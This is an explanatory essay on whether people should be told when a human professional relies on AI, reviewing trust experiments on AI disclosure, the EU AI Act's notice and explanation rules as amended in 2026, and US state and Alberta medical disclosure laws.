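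People who cite the case as proof that disclosure destroys the benefit of AI are relying on the tweet without the correction. If Morris's later account is right, recipients gave higher ratings to labelled messages. This is still weak evidence, because Morris told NBC he had no official data to share, the helpers chose when to use the AI, and the faster replies may have improved the ratings by themselves. Koko also did not compare labelled AI messages with unlabelled ones.

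Morris's explanation of his own unease is more useful than his numbers. He compared an AI message to an e-card, which means less than a paper card with the same words because the sender didn't go to a shop, choose it and post it. Schilke and Reimann's participants had similar doubts about effort and sincerity. In emotional support, a stranger's time and attention are a large part of what the recipient gets, so the recipient is not mistaken to value a message less after learning its origin.

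### What the professional did with the AI

The penalty also depends on how the professional uses the AI. In the two German experiments by Schaffernak and colleagues, people imagined four visits to an eye doctor, ranging from routine diabetes screening to an emergency with a detached retina. The first experiment had 489 participants. The doctor used either no AI, AI that added highlighting to images of the eye (descriptive support), or AI that also suggested a diagnosis (diagnostic support).

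On a seven-point scale, trust in the medical decisions averaged 5.37 with descriptive support and 5.00 with diagnostic support. Ratings of the doctor's trustworthiness were 5.40 and 4.93. With diagnostic support, people also felt more strongly that the process would overlook what was unique about them. Their willingness to follow the advice was 5.62 with descriptive support and 5.42 with diagnostic support, a difference that could be due to chance.

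The second experiment, with 570 people, repeated these findings and varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. Diagnostic support again did worse than descriptive support when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together. When the doctor first assessed the images alone, the difference was no longer significant. In written comments, participants worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor, and said that an independent judgement would make them more confident.

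That worry is reasonable, because professionals in other experiments often followed bad advice. So people who know a little about how a doctor uses AI can respond to something that affects the quality of the decision. The advertisements gave participants no such detail. Schaffernak and colleagues did not say whether the AI had agreed with the doctor, which real patients might well ask.

AI can improve a professional's standing. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 166 people imagined being patients and watched a simulated ultrasound scan for a blood clot. The technician consulted reference material, asked an AI for help, or worked while an AI monitored the scan and stepped in when necessary. People rated the technician's expertise highest under automatic monitoring. They may have seen constant monitoring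 as a safety feature and a request for help as a sign of doubt, though the study did not establish the reason. Ratings of the technician fell after a mistake, even if the AI had caught it. Each of the six groups had fewer than 30 people.

Outside medicine, the results are also less uniform than the 13 Arizona experiments suggest. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites studies that found similar penalties in news, but also an advertising study that found effects in both directions. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues with summaries of research papers. Readers speculated about who had written the summaries when there was no statement about AI. Including one ended the speculation and made the summaries seem more trustworthy. Disclosure may therefore help where people already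 suspect AI. Many patients could soon be in that position, since almost half of those in the Pew survey were unsure whether a provider had used AI in their care.

### A stranger in an advertisement and one's own doctor

Nearly all of this evidence concerns professionals whom the participants had never met. Schaffernak and colleagues chose unfamiliar doctors so that feelings about a real doctor would not affect the answers. Schilke and Reimann likewise studied trust in first encounters, and they say it remains to be seen whether the results hold in established relationships.

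Someone reading an advertisement knows almost nothing about the doctor, so one sentence about AI can strongly affect their trust. The same sentence adds little for a patient of ten years, who already knows whether the doctor listens, returns calls and has been right before. A doctor who advertises AI also appears to be proud of it, while one who mentions it during a consultation can explain what it was for and answer questions.

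Stating an intention is also easier than acting on it. A participant can decline an appointment with a fictitious doctor by clicking a button, but a real patient might have to find another doctor, wait several weeks and explain everything again. The tiny opt-out rate in the Swedish mammography trial is hard to interpret, but it suggests that people who express less trust in a survey may not act on it.

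Real patients whom Koshmanova and colleagues interviewed in Belgium placed their trust in the physician, not the system. One wanted AI to remain a supporting tool, "so you would always have a doctor in front of you". If the doctor is still there and still responsible, learning about the tool may do little to reduce trust. However, these patients already thought highly of their care, and others may not.

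The experiments could also understate the loss of trust, because participants judged a stranger in an advertisement who had never let them down. A patient who discovers that her own doctor has sent her AI-drafted messages for a year may reread them and wonder which kind words were his. A study could follow real patients before and after their clinic begins to label its messages, and record whether they keep their appointments and take their medicines.

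### More trust and better-founded trust

Given these results, a hospital manager might decide not to tell patients about AI use. Patients who lose trust in their doctor may delay treatment or seek second opinions they do not need. In the later advertising study, people said they were less likely to follow the treatment plan of a doctor who used AI. The manager could therefore argue that a notice meant to show patients respect harms them if it lowers their trust in good care.

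Trust can be too high, but the argument treats more trust as better. Trust in someone is well founded when it fits the evidence about how competent, careful and honest they are. Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025), in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, use the term "calibrated trust" for knowing when to trust an AI system and when to distrust it. The same standard can apply to the person using the system.

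The size of a drop in trust after disclosure does not show whether patients are better or worse informed. Suppose patients believe that a radiologist finds 75 of every 100 cancers, and a notice about AI lowers their estimate to 65. If the software is good and the radiologist now finds 80, the drop makes their estimate less accurate. If the software is poor and the radiologist follows it too readily, finding only 60, the same drop makes their estimate more accurate.

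The experiments on doctors cannot settle this either, because their doctors were fictional and had no real success rate. They do suggest that the same public can react mistakenly or sensibly, depending on what it is told. People are probably wrong to think a doctor less competent for using AI to handle paperwork, but it is reasonable for them to have more confidence in a doctor who examines the images before seeing the AI's diagnosis, since that is a sensible safeguard.

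In the Duke survey, some people's earlier trust probably rested on a false belief, if they assumed that a clinician had written every unlabelled message. The AI's writing had its largest advantage in how cared for people felt. A patient who reads a long, warm reply may conclude that her doctor took time to think about her. If the doctor spent ten seconds approving a draft, that conclusion is wrong, even if the medical advice is accurate. Her good feeling depends partly on not knowing that AI wrote the reply, so it is a poor reason not to tell her.

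Professionals do not have to reveal everything that would lower trust, such as a bad night's sleep. They need to disclose a fact only if it has some relevance to what the patient is relying on. The use of AI is relevant if it proposed the diagnosis or wrote a message of sympathy. The use of scheduling software usually is not, and disclosing it might lower trust without correcting any belief that mattered.

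Cavalier and colleagues argue that patients should be told, because the source of medical information is relevant to their care and hiding it would worsen an existing imbalance of power between patients and clinicians. This position is easier to hold because the loss of satisfaction in their survey was small. It would be harder to hold if disclosure led many patients to refuse life-saving treatment, but none of these experiments measured that. The German studies found no significant difference in willingness to follow advice between the two kinds of AI support, but this is only partly reassuring because the participants had no real illness and no treatment to refuse.

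If a notice misleads people into thinking worse of good care, telling them more is a better remedy than silence. Stroud and colleagues asked 42 American patients in online focus groups what they would need to know to trust an AI tool. The patients mentioned its accuracy, its manufacturer and whether it had been tested on people like them. Thirty-one thought it important for providers to explain how they had used the AI's result in reaching a decision. With such information, a patient could tell a tested product from an untested one.

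But more detail may not restore trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 people read news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust fell only with the detailed disclosure, but readers checked sources more often with either kind. The detailed disclosure failed by the manager's standard because it made readers more suspicious. But readers who check a source before believing an article may end up trusting the right articles. Patients have fewer ways to check, but they can ask whether the doctor agrees with the AI and why.

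The penalty is most clearly unfair when it falls on some professionals but not on others who work the same way. If two doctors use the same software, the one who mentions it may lose patients to the one who doesn't, even though the care is identical. Patients who switch would be wrongly assuming that the second doctor doesn't use it. Schilke and Reimann warn that a mandatory rule could have the same effect if only conscientious people obeyed it, so they recommend strong enforcement. If every doctor who used the software had to say so, patients would no longer be misled by a doctor's silence, and disclosure would put an individual doctor at much less of a disadvantage.

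## What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Three of them could help someone who deals only with a human intermediary:

- Article 50(1) makes chatbots and similar systems identify themselves as AI. It already applies, but not to AI output that a human passes on.
- Article 26(11) makes organisations tell people when certain high-risk AI systems help to decide something about them. Legislators postponed it from August 2026 to December 2027.
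- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some of these decisions. Its own date did not move, but it probably has little effect before December 2027.

Under the Act, loan applicants will be entitled to both a notice and an explanation, while airline passengers and most patients whose radiologists use AI will get neither.

### When a human passes on the AI's words

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Article 50(1) requires providers to design any system that interacts directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

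Paragraph 30 of the guidance, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, explains what "directly" means. Interaction is normally direct when the system itself answers a person in real time or near real time. It is not direct when someone receives AI output without interacting with the system, for example because another person passed it on. A separate list of excluded systems includes backend decision support, where the user sees the output but cannot interact with the system. A score on a loan officer's screen would often fit this category, so Article 50(1) might not require the software to identify itself even to the officer.

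The Commission says the rule is meant to help people make informed decisions about AI output, avoid relying on it too much and adjust their trust. The same help could be useful to a customer who gets an AI-written reply from a human agent. Such customers are excluded because of the word "directly" in the Act, and the Commission does not claim in its guidance that they need the information less.

This gives companies a reason to place an employee between a chatbot and its customers, even if the employee does little more than click "send". The Commission anticipated this problem, and under paragraph 30 companies should not use the mere possibility of human review to avoid the rule. If a service mixes AI and human replies, it must disclose the AI ones unless humans who are the customer's main contacts have properly reviewed and sent them.

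Paragraph 30 does not define a proper review. The agents in the Taobao trial usually sent AI suggestions unedited. In the EU, that alone would not prove that their reviews were inadequate, because an agent may read a good suggestion, agree with it and send it unchanged. Timing would be better evidence, because an agent who sends a long reply after one second cannot have read it. But the provider owes this duty and usually cannot control how carefully another company's staff read.

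Article 50(3) does protect people who deal only with a human intermediary. Organisations that use a system to infer emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face, must inform the people exposed to it, even if they never interact with it. If a bank's call centre shows its staff how angry each caller sounds, the bank has to tell the callers. Article 50 does not require the bank to tell them that a model suggested what the employee said.

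The guidance does not bind the courts. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The duty to tell people

Article 26(11) is much closer to what supporters of disclosure want. Deployers of high-risk systems that Annex III of the Act lists by use must tell people that they are subject to a system's use if it helps make or makes decisions about them ("make decisions or assist in making decisions", as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page). For law enforcement uses, a separate data protection directive governs what people are told.

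The duty covers systems that "assist" in making decisions, so a bank cannot avoid it by having a loan officer make every decision. The bank must also notify everyone the system assesses, including applicants whose loans are approved. The duty falls on the bank, not the officer, so the bank can choose whether to inform applicants through the officer, a letter or the application form.

The article does not specify the notice's content. Recital 93, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says the notice should include the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves. A bank could follow Recital 93 by telling applicants: "We use an AI system to estimate whether applicants will repay. A loan officer sees its score before approving or refusing a loan. If we refuse you, you can ask us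 to explain the AI's role." The bank would not have to reveal the score, how often the system errs or which company built it.

More detail may follow, because legislators have added Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines.

Article 26(11) also sets no deadline for the notice, whereas Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. An employee whose manager relies on AI to recommend promotions should therefore hear about it in advance. The wording of Article 26(11) still suggests that a bank should tell a loan applicant before it sends a refusal letter, because people "are subject to" a system while the organisation is using it. Earlier notice also lets the applicant correct her data or try another lender before a refusal.

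### The right to an explanation

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out the conditions for an explanation under Article 86:

- The deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than an infrastructure system under point 2.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree.
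- The person considers that it harms his or her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Someone who meets these conditions can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if the AI did not act alone, whereas the best-known rules on automated decisions in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, concern solely automated ones. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right.

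The right to an explanation is narrower than the duty to give notice. Article 26(11) requires notice even when a system only assists with a decision, whereas Article 86 applies only if the decision was taken "on the basis of" the system's output. A lender could admit that the officer saw a score but argue that she decided on other grounds. UnitedHealth Group makes a similar argument about nH Predict. Under the Act, the lender's argument might defeat a request for an explanation, but it would not excuse a failure to give notice. The experiments on automation bias are a reason to examine such arguments carefully.

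Missing records may also limit what the deployer can explain. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months if the logs are under their control. Banks must keep these logs with the documents required by financial law. Outside banking, someone who asks for an explanation a year after the decision may find that the organisation has deleted the output.

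Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the national authority, but a person who never received a notice will often have no such grounds.

### The exemption for systems without material influence

Some systems on the Annex III list are exempt. Under Article 6(3), which appears on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider must show that the system fits one of four descriptions. In lending, they might look like this:

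- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting uploaded documents by type.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed, such as the wording of an officer's letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as an officer's unusually high rate of refusals, without replacing or influencing the completed assessment unless a human properly reviews it.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by translating a foreign payslip.

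A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their financial situation or behaviour. Credit scoring does this, so a provider of a system that scores individual borrowers cannot use the exemption.

The provider first assesses whether its system is exempt, and the result affects the bank and its applicants. If the system is exempt, Articles 26(11) and 86 do not apply. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. A national authority can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But an applicant who received no notice because a provider wrongly claimed the exemption would have little chance of discovering the error.

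The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, takes the position that human involvement does not change a system's classification. Annex III lists systems by their intended purpose, and a credit-scoring system has the same purpose whether or not an officer checks the score. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if having that oversight meant a system was no longer high-risk.

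The human's role can still help a provider show that a system's task is procedural or preparatory, or that it only improves finished work. An instruction that a human must review the output is not enough. A provider also cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting a system into modules. If one module extracts a borrower's income, another ranks applicants, and together they materially influence the decision, the Commission would assess them as a single system.

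A bank could also ask a general chatbot to assess borrowers, even if nobody designed it for that. The European Commission would treat a system marketed for almost any purpose as high-risk unless its provider clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses. One line in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promotes those uses. A bank that gives a general chatbot a high-risk purpose can itself take on a provider's duties.

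The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for these guidelines, but the Commission still presents them as a draft on its website. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, the consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding, although the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach.

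### What the 2026 amendment postponed

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers. It did so mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The three sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk as regulated products.

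Article 26 is in the third section, so the start date for its duties to inform borrowers and workers moved too. Article 50 is in a different chapter and its start date did not change, although providers of older systems that generate text or images have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output.

Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a later chapter, in a section on remedies. The amendment does not postpone it, so it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. A borrower refused a loan in December 2026 could cite it, but the lender would have two good replies.

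One argument against the borrower is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems in Annex III, and the rule that makes those systems high-risk, Article 6(2), does not apply until December 2027. The borrower could answer that the list already exists and that legislators could have postponed Article 86 too. This answer seems weaker, because the list has no legal effect without Article 6(2).

The other reply is that the Act may not apply to older systems. Under the amended Article 111(2), it applies to providers and users of a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates only if the system's design later changes significantly. This exemption probably covers Article 86 as well as the notice duty, since both apply only to high-risk systems. It would protect nearly every lender whose system is in use today.

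The exemption could last many years beyond 2027. It applies to a system's type and model, so it also covers later copies if the first was on the market before December 2027. For example, a bank could buy an unchanged copy of such a scoring system in 2029 and not have to notify applicants under the Act. Lenders often retrain their models, so how many borrowers are notified may depend on whether routine retraining counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are unchanged.

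The draft classification guidelines still give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems, although legislators replaced that date two months after the draft appeared.

### Lending, radiology and air traffic control

The Act treats the three main cases very differently. The table assumes that the system is new enough for the rules to apply and that the professional reviews its output before dealing with the affected person.

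| | Loan officer with a credit score | Radiologist with software that reads scans | Air traffic controller with a tool that predicts conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III lists this use | Yes | No | No |
| Article 50(1) requires disclosure to the affected person | No | No | No |
| Article 26(11) requires a notice | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | No | No |
| Article 86 gives a right to an explanation | Yes, if the decision is harmful; in practice from 2 December 2027 | No | No |

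#### Lending

Annex III covers AI systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit scores, but not systems that detect financial fraud. If a fraud model wrongly flags an applicant, she may therefore get no notice under the Act, although she may have more reason to contest the result than someone with a low credit score.

Business loans are mostly outside the rule. The Commission's draft guidelines exclude systems that assess companies, or that assess an owner who backs a company's loan. Self-employed people count as natural persons, but a system that uses only their business data does not evaluate them as natural persons. Two self-employed electricians who apply to different banks could have different rights if only one bank's system also uses data on personal spending.

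The Act is less clear about who the deployer is when a lender buys scores from a credit bureau that runs the model. In its guidance on Article 50, the Commission describes a deployer as an organisation that decides whether and how to use a system, even if it has no technical control over it. That could describe the lender. But in one of the Commission's examples, a company is not a deployer when it commissions an advertisement without deciding whether the agency uses AI. If the same reasoning applied to purchased scores, the duty to inform applicants would fall on a bureau that many of them have never dealt with.

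#### Medicine

Radiology software can be high-risk without appearing in Annex III. Annex I of the Act lists EU product safety laws, including the one on medical devices. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, an AI system covered by one of these laws is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if the law requires an independent body to assess the product before sale. Much software that reads scans is likely to meet both conditions.

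From August 2028, a hospital that uses AI software classed as high-risk only as a medical device must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs, but it will not have to tell patients. Articles 26(11) and 86 apply only to systems covered by Annex III, so they exclude this software. Medical software that needs no independent assessment is not high-risk by this route, and hospitals will not have to tell patients about it either. In the Swedish mammography trial, the invitation mentioned the AI, but the Act would not require a hospital to disclose the same kind of software in routine screening.

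Among medical uses, Annex III lists emergency patient triage and systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for healthcare services. A hospital will therefore have to tell a patient if AI helps determine her place in the emergency department queue but, oddly, not if AI helps a radiologist find a fracture on her X-ray during the same visit.

A program that moves scans with suspected strokes to the top of a radiologist's list is harder to classify. The hospital could argue that the program sorts images, and the patient could reply that it determines who gets treated first. The amendment allows for systems that are both medical devices and listed in Annex III, and a patient could rely on Articles 26(11) and 86 for such a system.

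A tool like nH Predict would also be a borderline case in Europe. For private health insurance, Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing but does not mention decisions to end coverage. It also covers AI that public authorities use to reduce or revoke essential benefits, and the draft guidelines extend this to private companies that do such work on an authority's behalf. A patient's right to a notice could therefore depend on whether the insurer was working for a public authority.

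The gap probably exists because the two lists have different purposes. Annex I concerns product safety, where independent testing may protect patients better than a notice. Annex III includes many decisions about people's rights and opportunities, where the person affected may need to argue their own case. But a diagnosis is also a decision about a particular person, and a missed tumour can do more harm than a refused loan. For now, a patient who wants a right to know about AI in radiology has to look to other laws and the rules of the medical profession.

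#### Aviation

The Act barely applies to air traffic control. Annex III includes safety components for road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not for air traffic. Adding air traffic to the same point of Annex III would not help passengers much, because Article 86 excludes every system listed under that point, and a controller's instruction to an aircraft is hard to describe as a decision about each person on board.

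Annex I lists the EU's main aviation safety regulation, but only for unmanned aircraft and their equipment. The listing is in Section B, and most of the AI Act does not apply to products in that section. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The 2026 amendment extended this obligation to seven more articles of the aviation regulation.

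Those technical requirements include risk management, data quality and human oversight. The duty to inform affected people is in a different section of the Act, which the instruction does not mention. Even if the Commission copied all those requirements into aviation law, nobody would have to tell a pilot or passenger that a controller had used AI.

#### How the gaps could close

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation, but only within the annex's eight existing areas and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. It must consider, among other factors, whether a human can override the system. Human involvement can therefore help keep a use off the list, although it would not remove a system already listed. Reading scans does not fit easily into any of the eight areas, although someone might argue that it falls under access to essential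 public services.

Adding a new area to Annex III would require legislation. By 2 August 2028, the day the duties for AI medical devices begin, the Commission must report on whether Annex III needs new areas and whether Article 50 should cover more kinds of systems.

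## Disclosure rules in medicine

The malpractice insurer PICA explains in *Should Physicians Disclose the Use of AI to Patients?* (2026) that no single federal law in the United States requires doctors to disclose every use of AI. States have begun to write their own rules, which differ on whether a professional's review removes the need for disclosure. A California clinic can omit the AI disclosure from an AI-written message once a licensed professional has reviewed it. In Texas, a doctor who uses AI for diagnosis must review the records it creates and also tell patients about its use.

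The table compares California's AB 3030, which appears in Counsel Stack's *California § 1339.75* (2024), with the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* and with HB 149, now part of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025).

| | California AB 3030 | Texas SB 1188 | Texas HB 149 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use covered | Generative AI that writes or speaks to patients about their health | AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations | AI "used in relation to" a health care service or treatment |
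| Who must tell the patient | The hospital, clinic or doctor's office | The practitioner who uses the AI | The provider of the service or treatment |
| When | In the message itself | No deadline | By the day the service or treatment first takes place |
| Exceptions | Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed | None | In an emergency, the notice can come later |

### California's exemption for reviewed messages

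AB 3030 requires a message produced by generative AI to include a disclaimer saying so and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer goes at the top of a letter or email and at both the start and the end of an audio message. It must stay on display throughout an online chat or video. Messages about appointments, bills and other clerical matters need no disclaimer.

None of this applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The law does not define a review or require the reviewer to change anything, spend a minimum time on the draft or keep a record. The reviewer does not have to be the doctor the patient knows, because the definition of a provider also covers people licensed in other health professions, such as nurses, but a receptionist's review would not count.

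One can defend the exemption as a fair exchange. A clinic that wants to avoid the label has to pay a clinician to review the message, and the clinician may catch a dangerous mistake. A label does not correct the mistake, and a patient who knows AI wrote the message still cannot easily tell that a dose is wrong.

It is hard to check whether someone who claims to have reviewed a message actually did. A nurse with 60 drafts to approve in a morning may send most of them unedited, much as Taobao's agents did. A patient who receives a poorly reviewed message then has no AI label to prompt them to check it.

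If a clinic uses the exemption whenever it can, patients can infer from a label that no licensed provider has read the message. That is more useful to them than the disclaimer's text, which is only that AI generated the message. They can infer much less from an unlabelled message, because the doctor may have written it or approved an AI draft in a few seconds.

AB 3030's second limit, which matters more for diagnosis, is that it covers only AI that creates "synthetic" content. According to commentary on LexBlog, this means newly created output, as opposed to a prediction or recommendation about existing data. A program that estimates a patient's risk of a stroke therefore falls outside the law. So a patient may learn that AI worded a message but not that AI contributed to the medical judgement in it.

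State licensing authorities enforce the law against hospitals and clinics, and the medical boards enforce it against physicians. The law does not list a lawsuit by the patient among its remedies.

### Two Texas laws that overlap

Texas passed both of its laws in 2025. Neither was specifically about AI in health care, according to the Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use*. SB 1188 mostly concerns electronic health records, including where hospitals may store them, while HB 149 is a general AI law. This may be why the two fit together badly.

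Texas's SB 1188, in force since 1 September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they act within their licence, no other law forbids the use, and they review all AI-created records to the Texas Medical Board's standards. A separate sentence requires them to disclose their use of AI to their patients, so reviewing the records does not remove the duty to disclose.

The law does not prescribe any wording or form. According to the law firm Phelps Dunbar, a practitioner can disclose verbally or in writing, but each provider has to decide who will do it and where to document it. It is also unclear whether the disclosure must concern a particular diagnosis. The law requires practitioners to disclose "the practitioner's use of that technology" to "the practitioner's patients". A doctor could argue that one general statement to all patients is enough, but a patient could reply that such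 a statement does not reveal whether the doctor used AI for that patient.

Courts can impose penalties of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one. The maximum rises to $250,000 if the violator knowingly used health information for financial gain. A licensing body can take disciplinary action after three violations.

HB 149 took effect on 1 January 2026. It sets a clearer deadline than SB 1188 and gives more detail about the form of the notice, which must be conspicuous and in plain language and may be a link to a web page. But it is unclear whether the law covers AI that the patient never deals with, which is the most important question here.

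The difficulty arises because one provision requires government agencies to tell consumers that they are "interacting with an artificial intelligence system", and another requires health care providers to give the same disclosure whenever AI is "used in relation to" a service or treatment. When detection software analyzes a patient's scan, the patient does not interact with the software in any ordinary sense.

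In *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*, an article for the Texas Medical Association, Pierce (2025) says the duty applies when the patient interacts with an AI system. PICA emphasises the law's breadth, since it covers AI used in relation to care. Pierce's reading fits the prescribed message but gives little weight to "used in relation to", which legislators could easily have replaced with "interacts". PICA's reading follows that wording, but taken literally it would require a radiology department to tell patients something untrue. A cautious hospital can satisfy both readings with a notice that covers software for reading scans as well as any system patients interact with.

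Only the state attorney general can take a provider to court under HB 149, and patients cannot sue. The attorney general must first give the provider 60 days to correct the violation. A provider that does not correct it faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000, or $80,000 to $200,000 if the court finds that the violation was impossible to correct. The law also creates an online complaint form.

### Other designs from 2026

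Most 2026 state laws on health AI concern chatbots, insurers or therapy. A few take a different approach to disclosing AI involvement to people who deal only with a human.

Rhode Island and Louisiana require notice when AI records or documents a visit. Rhode Island's rule, quoted in full in Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island’s new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026), says providers must notify patients that AI is documenting the visit and must check the result for accuracy afterwards. Unlike in California, checking the result does not remove the need for notice. The rule does not cover other uses of AI, such as reading X-rays.

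Senator Pamela Lauria, one of the law's sponsors, said in the Rhode Island Legislature's *Law sponsored by Sen. Lauria, Rep. Tanzi requires disclosure of AI use* (2026) that patients would also be able to opt out. The law contains no opt-out. A patient can ask the doctor to turn the software off, but the law does not require the doctor to agree.

Louisiana Legislature's *HB 475 Engrossed* (2026) shows that a House committee removed the bill's requirement to get the patient's consent before using AI to transcribe a conversation. The final version, summarised in Louisiana Legislature's *ACT 649 (HB 475)* (2026), instead requires disclosure before the appointment. A licensing board can discipline a professional who fails to disclose, but the patient cannot win damages without proving gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

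Mental health care still has consent rules. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes two, including one in Maine that requires mental health professionals to get consent before they use AI to record or listen to a session. The client must also receive written information about the tool's purpose and about how the professional will store, use and delete the data (Manatt Health, *Health AI Policy Tracker*, 2026).

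Arizona's rule, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broader. Behavioural health professionals will have to get and document informed consent before providing services that involve AI. This appears to cover therapists who use AI between sessions to plan treatment, even if the client never encounters the software. If so, clients will have a chance to refuse, which few patients in other kinds of care have.

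Some states require insurers to disclose AI use to a regulator. Silverboard and colleagues report that insurers in Maryland must now tell the state each quarter how many adverse decisions they made and whether they used AI or other software to make them. Washington will collect the number of requests for advance approval that insurers denied with the help of AI. These figures could help a regulator notice a sudden rise in denials like the one at UnitedHealthcare. From January 2027, Utah will require insurers to disclose AI use to patients and their doctors as well as to the state.

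Colorado, by contrast, replaced its broad AI law in May 2026, before the original had taken effect. According to Manatt Health, organisations can now usually satisfy the notice requirement with a prominent statement on a public website. Most health care providers are exempt, as are medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration regulates. The exemption does not cover AI that helps decide whether a patient qualifies for financial assistance, so a hospital may have to disclose that use but not the use of AI to help find tumours.

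California Governor Gavin Newsom signed more than twenty AI laws in September 2026, and Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* identifies three that will significantly affect health care. A news report, *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), explains that doctors and other licensed providers will be able to use their own professional judgement when AI tools contribute to a patient's care. One of Cohen's strongest cases for disclosure is when the physician is not free to disagree with the AI, but patients have less need of a warning about that if the law prevents it.

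### Alberta's rule for physicians

The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Alberta (CPSA), which regulates doctors in the Canadian province, requires disclosure for a wider range of AI than any of these state laws. *When using AI, what does a physician or physician assistant need to tell patients* (CPSA, 2026), an answer posted on 21 May, states that physicians and physician assistants must tell patients when they use AI, including software that writes notes. They must also explain the AI's role, benefits, risks and limitations in plain language, and obtain "meaningful consent where appropriate".

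This is a duty to explain as well as to disclose. It has no exemption for output that a doctor has reviewed, and it is not limited to diagnosis or generative AI. But the answer is only two sentences long and does not define AI, so a doctor could reasonably wonder whether it covers the ECG readers that hospitals have used for decades. It also does not explain when consent is appropriate.

PICA gives American doctors narrower advice. Where the law does not cover disclosure, it recommends telling patients when AI "meaningfully influences" a diagnosis, prognosis, treatment recommendation or message to a patient. Under this advice, a doctor would not have to disclose software that sharpens an image, though Alberta's rule arguably requires it. PICA's advice is easier to follow in a hospital that uses a lot of software, but it requires the doctor to judge the AI's influence, which experiments suggest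 people do poorly. Alberta's rule does not require that judgement, but it may lead to notices about trivial uses.

The college can set expectations for the doctors it regulates, whereas PICA is trying to reduce the risk of claims against its clients. PICA states that its advice does not establish a standard of care.

### What hospitals can do

These rules encourage different practices in each state. In Texas, HB 149 encourages hospitals to use a general notice, because they can link to it in new-patient forms and so give it before any treatment begins. In California, AB 3030 encourages clinics to have a professional approve each message, because approved messages need no label. Arizona's rule will require a documented consent procedure.

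Where no disclosure rule applies, a hospital can often use AI without telling the patient. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, does not mention AI directly. Pierce explains that it lets providers use patient information for treatment, payment and their own operations without asking permission. A hospital can therefore usually run a scan through diagnostic software without the patient's authorisation. Training a vendor's AI on the same scan may not count as any of these uses, so Pierce reports advice that doctors should ask vendors what they do with the data.

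Hospital leaders have not agreed on an answer either. In September 2026, *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, 2026) covered a debate on the question among the chief health information officer of the hospital group Mass General Brigham, the chief executive of K Health, and a cardiologist at ARPA-H, a federal health research agency.

Telling every patient spares staff from deciding whether each program counts as "diagnostic" or "generative", which is especially convenient for a hospital group that works in several states. It also protects the hospital if a patient later finds out about the AI, since Schilke and Reimann found that exposure damages trust more than disclosure does. PICA adds that failing to disclose an important use could raise concerns about consent and privacy.

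If a patient asks a follow-up question about a disclosure notice, the receptionist who handed it out cannot explain how a lung scanner's software works, and the doctor may not know which programs handled the patient's scan. These difficulties are reasons to prepare staff before introducing a notice, but not to go without one.

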